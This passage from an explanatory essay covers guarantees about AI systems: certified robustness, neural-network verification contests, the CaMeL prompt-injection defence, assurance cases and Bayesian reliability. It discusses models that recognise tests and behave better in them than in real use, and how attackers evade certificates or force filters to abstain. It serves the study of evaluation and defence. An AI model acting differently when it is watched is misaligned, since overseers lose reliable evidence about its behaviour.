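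In matching, language models can even reverse the ordering found in people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. For the first two procedures in the table, it reused instructions from an experiment with people by Cerrone and colleagues. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is designed to give applicants places they like better, but lets some of them gain by lying. Random serial dictatorship lets applicants choose in a random order, and top trading cycles lets them trade their priorities.

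| Procedure | Strategyproof | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version than under ordinary deferred acceptance, but the models showed the opposite pattern. Anyone relying on these models to choose the procedure that gets more honest rankings from people would have chosen the wrong one. The human figures in the last two rows come from other experiments with different instructions, so the comparison is only rough.

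Models can also respond to explanations differently from people. Zhu and colleagues told four models that a rejection under deferred acceptance only redirects an application and never eliminates it. The share of school pairs that the models put in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Explanations tested on people had a small average effect, which is a reason not to expect people to improve as much, although those explanations were worded differently.

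Some models were probably also trained on text about these procedures. Hoshino and colleagues found that their models' output included the names of mechanisms and dominant strategies that the instructions had left out. If a model draws on the theorem, its choices can't show whether a person who has never heard of the theorem would see that honesty is safe.

Models may be more useful for finding lies that help the liar, since one such lie disproves strategyproofness whether or not a person would have thought of it. Hoshino and colleagues also tested the Boston mechanism, in which each school's acceptances are final, so a rejected applicant may find their second choice already full. The models often misreported, and many of those that did got a place higher in their true preferences than the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. That comparison doesn't quite prove that lying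 helped, because other applicants had changed their rankings too. A proper test would rerun the match, changing only one applicant's ranking to an honest one. Even that would miss tricks like Ben's, because each model in these experiments had a single identity.

If people let AI agents bid or apply for them, the models' behaviour will matter directly, and it can depend on details that an incentive proof ignores. Hoshino and colleagues gave models the same matching problems framed as a job market, high-school admissions and nursery admissions. The models were significantly less honest in the job market, although the preferences and rules were identical.

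## What can be guaranteed about machine-learning systems?

The rules of the second-price auction fit into one sentence, so anyone can reason from them to every case. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and for most tasks, such as recognising cats in photographs, nobody can write down exactly what the network should do. Researchers therefore prove narrower guarantees. They prove that a network's answer won't change if the input changes slightly, or they put the network inside an ordinary program and prove something about the program.

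### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) apply it to images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. Choose a noise size *s*. Add a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* to every pixel value, and record the classifier's answer.
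2. Repeat this many times with fresh noise. The most common answer becomes the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the share of noisy copies that got this answer, calculate a lower bound *p* on its true probability, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the smoothed answer, where

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. If *s* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, the radius *R* is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or shift each of a thousand pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

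The formula works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and if the move is small compared with *s*, the old and new clouds largely overlap. The vote falls furthest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move, separates the copies that get the winning answer from the rest. In that case, a move of size *r* lowers the winning share from *p* to

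$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{s}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. Every other classifier with the same *p* does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

Random trials give protection here because the defender adds fresh noise after the attacker has chosen the input. They usually give little protection against an adversary who can make that choice. The noise also limits how fast the result can change, and a finite search needs such a limit to bound the worst case. For any network, moving the image by one unit lowers Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) by at most 1/*s*.

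Suppose the defender draws 100,000 noisy copies and they all get the same answer. The calculation is then the one for failure-free trials. At 99.9% confidence, the lowest probability that the result leaves open solves

$$p^{100{,}000} = 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.99993 \quad \text{and} \quad R \approx 3.8\,s.$$

With 100,000 samples, the method can certify a radius of at most 3.8*s*. A classifier that gave the same answer to every possible image would have an infinite true radius, but the method would still certify only that much. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3*s*.

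A larger *s* gives a larger radius, but the noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each radius, the table gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on untouched images, the share of images it classified correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, and the *s* that maximized this share.

| Radius | Right on untouched images | Right and certified | Noise size *s* |
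|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

The guarantee is statistical. At 99.9% confidence, an unlucky draw of noise produces a wrong certificate at most one time in 1,000, so a defender who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten wrong certificates.

The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A working system uses a limited number and abstains if the vote is too close. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can stay within the certified radius and still make the vote close enough to force the system to abstain. That is enough to get past a content filter that lets undecided images through.

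### Following a range of inputs through the network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input value and, without sampling, calculates layer by layer a range that must contain each unit's output. If the score range for the network's answer lies entirely above the score range for every other answer, no input change within the starting ranges can alter the answer.

The ranges computed by bound propagation are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy it, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't record that the copies are equal. The extra width builds up over many layers, until the final ranges overlap and the method can't certify anything. A certificate is therefore certain, apart from bugs and rounding errors,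 but a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

Better methods track how units depend on each other. They can also split a problem into cases, such as whether a unit is on or off, and bound each case separately. Given enough time, splitting can settle the question for many types of network, as the integer programs for learned auctions do. However, the number of cases can double with every unit that needs splitting.

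In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) compare what the two approaches require. Bound propagation typically needs only one pass through the network, but it takes a lot of time and memory, and more of both for larger networks. Developers also have to train the network specially and avoid some designs. Smoothing needs thousands of runs, but it works with almost any network, uses no more memory than the network itself and can run on many machines at once. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph by smoothing took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

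Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) write in *Contract And Conquer* that few working systems use certified methods, partly because these methods slow inference, restrict network design and reduce accuracy. They expect developers who have to meet new AI regulations to look for alternatives.

### The size of networks in verification contests

Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool has to prove that the property holds or produce an input that violates it.

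The networks entered had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, which are the numbers set in training, but a tool may run out of time on any of them. Only 18 of the 3,618 problems used the largest network, an image classifier. Some other large networks had very few inputs that could vary. One with 67 million parameters had two, and an image generator with 68 million had five. Vision transformers are related to the networks behind large language models, which have billions of parameters, but those in a benchmark devoted to them had between 68,000 and 76,000.

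Size is one obstacle, and stating the property to be proved is another. The competition's properties relate a network's input numbers to its output numbers, for example "if every pixel stays within this range, the score for this road sign stays highest". Nobody knows how to write "never helps anyone to build a weapon" in that form, so even a tool that could handle a large language model couldn't prove it.

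The competition also shows how much a proof about a network depends on the prover. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false claim that a property holds is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the tools in effect test each other's proofs adversarially.

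One entrant, SobolBox, finished 12th using search alone. It samples inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". In the terms used for auctions, SobolBox has only a lower bound on the worst case and reports it as if it were the upper bound. The second-place tool, vibecheck, tries to prove properties, but its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and a mistake in its code could undermine every proof it produces.

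Rounding causes problems even for careful tools, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact but computers round them. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, they ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and counted it as a refutation only if it broke the original property exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so rounding can still change the result for inputs very close to the limit.

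### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that people read too much into these certificates. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same within a given distance of an input, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with a probability of 0.75 under noise. Smoothing still certifies that answer for every input.

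Something very similar happened in a study of perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of images, designed so that similar images get similar fingerprints. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise previously reported harmful pictures, and people try to evade them by altering a picture slightly before uploading it again. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim et al., 2026) protects eight existing hashes with a method called DualShield. The method adds noise to both the stored picture and the uploaded one, compares them many times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. It also makes small changes to a picture before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise.

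One of the eight, C-PDQ, has the joint-highest certified radius in the study, and no attack succeeded against the version protected by DualShield. But in the configuration tested, C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without DualShield. A hash that matches everything will still match a picture after any alteration, so C-PDQ's certificates are valid but have no practical value. Only the separate test on unrelated pictures revealed the problem.

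A certificate also doesn't show that an input is unaltered. Suppose an attacker alters a picture by a distance of 2, and the network gives the same wrong answer for every picture within 0.5 of the altered one. The altered picture then gets a valid certificate with a radius of 0.5. The defender, who sees only the altered picture, can conclude that no change smaller than 0.5 produced this answer, but a larger one may have. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, because a certificate marks out a region they needn't search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

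Their third objection is that a certificate covers only the stated kind of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, so the rotated version usually falls far outside any certified radius, even though a person sees the same picture. DualShield made some hashes easier to evade with mild changes such as cropping and rotation. These changes let 0.5% of pictures evade a hash named SSCD before the defence was added and 23.6% afterwards. The certified radius didn't reflect this increase because the certificate doesn't cover such changes.

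The measure of distance matters too. A smoothing certificate limits the total size of a change, but many attacks limit only the largest change to any single value. For an image with *d* values, a certificate with radius *R* guarantees protection against those attacks only up to

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Sun and colleagues use images with 786,432 colour values and certify a radius of about 0.3, so the certificate covers a change of about 0.0003 to every value at once. The smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. Changing every value by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image by about 3.5, more than ten times the certified radius.

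### Certified radius and attack budget

In the perceptual-hash study, Sun and colleagues tested attacks that could make much larger changes than the certificates covered. The attackers knew the hash and the defence, and could change a picture by up to 40, 90 or 180, measured in the same units as the certified radius of 0.3.

| Permitted change | Average success against DualShield |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 0%, by certificate |
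| Up to 40 | 0.09% |
| Up to 90 | 4.6% |
| Up to 180 | 30.8% |

Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average across the three budgets. DualShield therefore seems to help a great deal, but nearly all the evidence comes from failed attacks. The certificate covers less than 1% of the smallest budget. For changes between 0.3 and 40, the only evidence is the attack results, and better attacks have broken many other defences with similar records.

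The certified radius is weak evidence about the hashes. With a noise size of 0.1 and 5,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, the largest radius the formula can give is 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes average this maximum, and the eighth averages 0.2987. Nearly all the votes must have been unanimous, so the noise size and the number of samples set the limit. The true safe distances could be far larger.

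Even 100,000 samples would give a radius of only 0.38, far short of 40. Certifying a change of 40 with 5,000 samples would take noise with a standard deviation of about 13. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable.

Sun and colleagues defend the certificate as a complement to the tests, because no future attack can succeed within the radius. That is true, but an attacker has no reason to keep changes that small. Cullen and colleagues consider a similar defence, that any certified improvement is still an improvement, and reply that a "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections. Their worry seems justified here, because someone who read only that DualShield formally guarantees its matches would misunderstand where its protection comes from.

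Certificates are more useful when an attacker can make only small changes of the certified kind. For example, if a factory sensor's readings are known to be off by no more than 1%, bound propagation could show that a network that reads the sensor gives a safe output throughout that range.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A developer can also limit what a network's output can do, without proving anything about the network itself. Several defenses against prompt injection do this. The best known is CaMeL, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines for use in companies.

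CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. The agent writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python and fixes it before reading any untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its origin and checks those labels against a set of policies before every action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email some meeting notes to Bob. The plan is to fetch the notes, look up Bob's address in the user's contacts and send the email. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no such step. If the user instead asks the agent to send the notes to the person listed in them as chair, the address comes from untrusted text. The interpreter can trace the address to that text, and a policy can require the user's approval before the email goes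 out.

CaMeL guarantees that no action breaks the policies, whatever the model writes. This covers injections nobody has thought of yet, because the argument doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests for this reason.

The guarantee doesn't cover the content of what the model writes. A hidden instruction in a web page can still make the agent's summary of that page false, since writing a summary breaks no policy. The guarantee also depends on people writing good policies, because any action that a badly written policy permits will go through. The interpreter must be correct too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that even the restricted Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. It recommends replacing Python with a small language designed for security,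 with simple conditions and loops that always end.

The design also makes the agent less useful. If a user writes "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the agent can't plan the task without reading the email. It can let the email choose the actions, which gives up the guarantee, or it can stop and ask the user. Users who have to approve many actions may start approving them without looking. Defences without any proof can also reduce an agent's usefulness, as the filter PIGuard did.

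### Proofs about AI in the physical world

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) groups several such approaches under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Each combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification within that model.

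Some researchers argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they want to require developers to show with high confidence that a system is safe. Supporters of related ideas have suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

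Critics reply that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough symbolic description of the relevant parts of the world. They point to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they did not prove that it would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian surface. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

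Biology is harder to model than a landing. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take days or years to do its damage. A simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect for a whole body.

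A correct proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine matches that design. To establish that, an inspector would have to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do this inspection and has to trust that the system is the one the proof describes.

Defenders of the approach answer that these objections target a broader claim than theirs. A DNA synthesiser can refuse sequences on a list without a model of the human body. That specification concerns strings of letters, and engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software meets it. This answer seems right, but the narrower proof guarantees less. It shows that the software will refuse any listed sequence, and gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

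AI could speed up some of this work. Language models already write many machine-checked proofs, but the critics complain mainly about specifications and models of the world, where progress has been slower. If producing these requires a far more capable AI, the guarantees might come too late to apply to that AI.

### One specification, many excluded attacks

A more modest argument for proof concerns the software around AI systems. Security engineers usually defend a program against a list of known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. The aim of many of these attacks is to make the program run the attacker's code. A proof that the program does its job can rule out all of them at once.

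If an online service adds positive numbers, a proof that all its answers are positive also rules out any attack that lets the attacker run arbitrary code on the service. Such an attacker could make the service answer zero, which the proof shows can't happen. The author of the specification doesn't need to mention attacks or know how they work. Proving any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do also rules out these attacks.

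The proof doesn't exclude an attack that can only replace one positive answer with another, because such an attack wouldn't violate this specification. A stricter specification, requiring every answer to be the correct sum, would exclude it. Neither specification covers information that leaks through the time a calculation takes. The proof also applies only as far as its model matches the machine. For example, the Meltdown flaw in processors bypassed seL4's protections without contradicting seL4's proof.

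The argument works for an AI system's login page, its interpreter and the software that stores its data, but not for the language model itself, because nobody has a specification of the model's correct behaviour. An attacker who gets a model to follow a hidden instruction hasn't made the computer run foreign code, and the software may be working exactly as intended.

### Models that behave differently in tests

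Without a proof about a language model, developers have to rely on tests, which often differ from real use. Tests may involve made-up companies, unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave, or wording from a well-known benchmark. A model that picks up on these signs may behave better in the test than in use, which weakens the test as evidence. An auction or a compiler normally can't do this. The behavior doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since training on similar tests could produce the same pattern.

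A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a bound on its failure rate. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, which would normally put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate at 95% confidence. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative about real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises every trial, the tests put no bound on its failure rate in real use. Testers usually don't know what share of trials a model recognises, so they can't easily correct for it.

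Searches for flaws lose detection power in the same way. If there is an even chance that the model recognises the search and shows no flaw throughout it, a detection power of 0.8 drops to 0.4. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to only about 0.38, instead of 0.17. Repeating the search doesn't help much if the model would recognise it again.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also check whether a model's behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test. If it doesn't change, that is evidence that the model doesn't respond to those signs, but it may still respond to others the testers haven't noticed.

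Proofs hold even if a model can recognise when it is being tested. A certificate from bound propagation covers every input in its range, and CaMeL's interpreter applies the same policies however the model behaves. But certificates for networks cover only small ranges of inputs, and an interpreter controls only the actions that pass through it. For everything else a language model does, including giving advice, developers still depend on tests that the model may recognise.

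## How do a proof and a test record combine?

Developers of critical systems usually have both proofs and tests, which can combine in two ways that give very different levels of confidence. In the first, the proof supports one step of the argument and the tests support another, and the conclusion needs both steps. In the second, the proof and the tests each support the whole conclusion, so one can make up for a weakness in the other.

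### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how to build one by breaking a claim about the whole system into narrower claims, until a proof, a test report or a review can support each one directly.

The auction house from the first section might claim that no bidder in its sales can gain by lying. The claim follows if the rules are strategyproof, the software follows the rules and each bidder uses only one name. The three-case proof supports the first condition, tests can support the second, and identity checks can support the third. Suppose the auction house is 99% sure of the rules, 95% sure of the software and 90% sure of the names, and these doubts are independent. It can be only about 85% sure of the conclusion. Even a perfect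 proof about the rules would raise that only to just under 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the broader claim must be true if the narrower ones are. For example, if a step divides "the system is safe" into one claim per hazard, the case also has to show that the list of hazards is complete. They treat a formal proof as one item of evidence, which shows that certain code meets a certain specification. The case needs separate claims about the proof tools and about whether the specification describes what users need. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", specific doubts that could overturn the argument.

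### Two legs for one claim

A two-legged argument supports one claim in two ways. A British defence standard suggested basing one leg on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. The case for Sizewell B's protection software had one leg about the quality of the development process and another about the finished product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much confidence a second leg of argument adds. In their example, the claim is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The test leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, such as that the tests resemble real use. If its assumptions are true, there is still a 10% chance that the claim is false. The total doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the tests alone give 81% confidence. The proof leg shows that the software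 meets its specification, but there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence.

If the assumptions of the two legs are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019, and confidence rises to 98.1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think that independence is unlikely. Engineers who discovered that their tests were unrealistic would probably also wonder whether they had misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification. If *r* is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions, the doubt in this example is

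$$r + 0.1\,(0.1 - r) = 0.01 + 0.9\,r.$$

If the assumptions fail independently, *r* is 0.01. If *r* is 0.05, confidence falls to 94.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *r* is 0.1 and confidence is 90%, so the tests add nothing to the proof.

The proof and the test record can also conflict. A single test failure refutes a claim of proof that the software has no faults, but the test record may still support a claim about the failure rate. By Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures, one failure and 6,635 successes still support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

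### What passed tests add to a proof

Bayesian statistics can combine a proof and a test record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs an expert can justify, and uses the assumptions least favourable to the system for the rest.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B. Some of the reasoning there seemed to be that if experts were fairly confident of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. If "fairly confident" means 99%, then in the worst case there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about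 1 in 100, ten times higher than 1 in 1,000. To justify 1 in 1,000 this way, the experts would need to be about 99.91% confident.

Passed tests make the worst case much less severe. Suppose verification justifies 0.9 confidence that a system is perfect. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it fails at some rate *x*. Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that spreading this 0.1 over several values of *x* can't produce a worse result than putting it all on one.

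A perfect system always passes *k* tests, and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of a failure on the next use after *k* passes is therefore

$$\frac{0.1\,x\,(1-x)^k}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-x)^k}.$$

Before any tests, the worst value of *x* is 1, which gives a 1 in 10 chance of failure. After 1,000 passes, a system with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny rate is unlikely to fail on the next use. The worst value is in between, at about 1 in 1,000. A system with that rate has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the result is

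$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.37}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.37} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 4 in 100,000.

An observer who has no proof and considers every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure after *k* passes at 1/(*k* + 2), or about 1 in 1,000 here. The proof lowers that chance by a factor of about 25, even though only the calculation with the proof assumes the worst case.

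The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next use for other levels of confidence.

| Prior confidence in perfection | Before testing | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | Certain | No limit below certain |

If prior confidence in perfection is zero and the expert can justify no other belief, the method gives no useful result. All the belief is then on faulty systems, so (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup> appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, which leaves *x*. Someone who was certain that a system fails half the time would have to attribute 1,000 passes to luck, and would still expect it to fail half the time. The expert's stated beliefs don't rule out such an extreme belief, or one with *x* even closer to 1. Either confidence in perfection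 or justified confidence in a very low failure rate would rule it out.

The 0.9 has to be a judgement, because a valid proof doesn't give the probability that its specification and model are right. Bertolino and Strigini thought a figure above 0.9 was plausible only in narrow cases. The tests also have to be independent, resemble real use and reveal every failure.

The figure of 4 in 100,000 applies to ordinary use. Against an attacker, the probability of perfection matters more. In the worst case, 1,000 passed tests leave that probability at 0.9, because any flaw may be too rare to appear in the tests.

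### How much future operation a clean record supports

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of reasoning to explain how regulators can certify aircraft without testing them for a billion hours. On its own, a run of *n* hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another *n*. But if engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say it is likely to run another 10*n* hours without a critical failure.

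The equal-weight formula from the section on failure rates gives only a 9% chance of lasting another 10*n* hours. With the engineers' prior 95% confidence that the system has no faults, the worst-case chance is about 96%. Nearly all of this comes from the prior, since a system without faults never fails, and the testing adds little more than one percentage point.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a new type of aircraft doesn't need assurance for its entire working life on its first day. Regulators can begin with enough assurance for the first few aircraft and the first few months, then use the record from those flights to justify the next stage. With this approach, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start.

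### One specification behind both legs

Testing relies on an oracle, which is whatever decides whether each result is right. If testers base the oracle on the same specification as the proof, one mistake in that specification can undermine both the proof and the tests.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) model this problem in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They assume, pessimistically, that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. The claim is again that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

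In one of their examples, the system passes verification and 4,602 tests, and there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests catch what the proof missed, and the remaining doubt is about 0.0002. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.098, over 400 times as much.

Combining two legs can still reduce doubt when their errors partly overlap. In another example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 0.014, which is far too low.

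### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful test or proof can make an expert less confident. In one example, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 67% after a system passes 17,921 tests.

The expert was almost sure that the system had a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000. At that rate, 17,921 tests should have produced about seven failures. They produced none, which was so unlikely that the expert's probability of a wrong oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also thought that a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification is probably unreliable. The clean run therefore raised the expert's probability that the system was unreliable.

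Adding a successful proof to a successful test record can lower confidence. In one example, an expert's confidence starts at 80%. It rises to 96.6% if the system passes only verification and to 99.96% if it passes only 10,006 tests, but to just 96.7% if it passes both.

1. Before seeing any evidence, the expert gives the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect. Imperfect systems almost never pass verification against a correct specification, so success was very unlikely if the specification is right.
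2. By assumption, success was certain if the specification is wrong.
3. The successful proof therefore makes a wrong specification much more likely. Its probability rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after both successes.
4. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, in which case the 10,006 passes mean nothing.

Success can lower confidence this way only if it is more likely when some assumption is wrong than when it is right, and if the system is also more likely to be unreliable when that assumption is wrong. Strong doubts about perfection combined with near certainty about the specification can produce this result. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in their example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the problem arises in real assessments. Their pessimistic assumption about wrong specifications probably exaggerates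 the problem, since a real verification can fail against a wrong specification.

Passed tests can't lower confidence that a system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test in this model, so

$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{passes})} \ge P(\text{perfect}).$$

A claim that the failure rate is below some limit lacks this protection, because a system can meet the limit and still be expected to fail some tests.

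### Passed tests that may be correlated

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some doubt about this assumption. In its model, the result of one test may make the same result more likely in another. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a system that fails 1 in 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests in a row. Something similar could happen if all the tests were unusually easy, or if the oracle missed every failure.

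The effect on confidence can be very large. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The expert starts out 63% confident that the system meets it, one of the starting points Salako and Zhao use, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. The table applies Salako and Zhao's theorem to these beliefs.

| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt |
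|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

In the worst case, the 5% doubt falls on systems that miss the target but give the same result on every test as on the first. Nearly all of these systems pass, however long the testing lasts. A system with independent results eventually fails, even if its failure rate is small. Under the expert's starting beliefs, such a system has about a 9% chance of passing 100,000 tests and about a 1% chance of passing a million. After a million passes, the system is about five times as likely to be one that misses the target and repeats its first result as one with independent results.

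For the first 20,000 tests, the passes mostly rule out bad systems, so confidence rises. After that, they mostly rule out good systems whose failures are rare, and confidence falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt about positive correlation, however small, is enough to make this fall happen eventually.

That proof assumes that the expert gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Testing never rules out a perfect system, so worst-case confidence can't fall below the prior probability of perfection. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that some belief in fault-free software greatly reduces the effect of correlation. A proof can therefore protect a long test record from this problem, provided the proof doesn't depend on the same mistake as the oracle.

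Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find cases where a test record with some failures supports more confidence than one with none. A single failure among many successes rules out the possibility that every test gives the same result as the first, and shows that the oracle can detect at least some failures. They also warn that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, successful tests will eventually lower it further, which makes testing futile.

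### Safety cases for AI models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for the claim that an advanced AI model lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires being about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. A more cautious rule that adds up the doubts gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%.

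Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially when a component depends on a forecast. A full safety case would be even harder, because with 50 components, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

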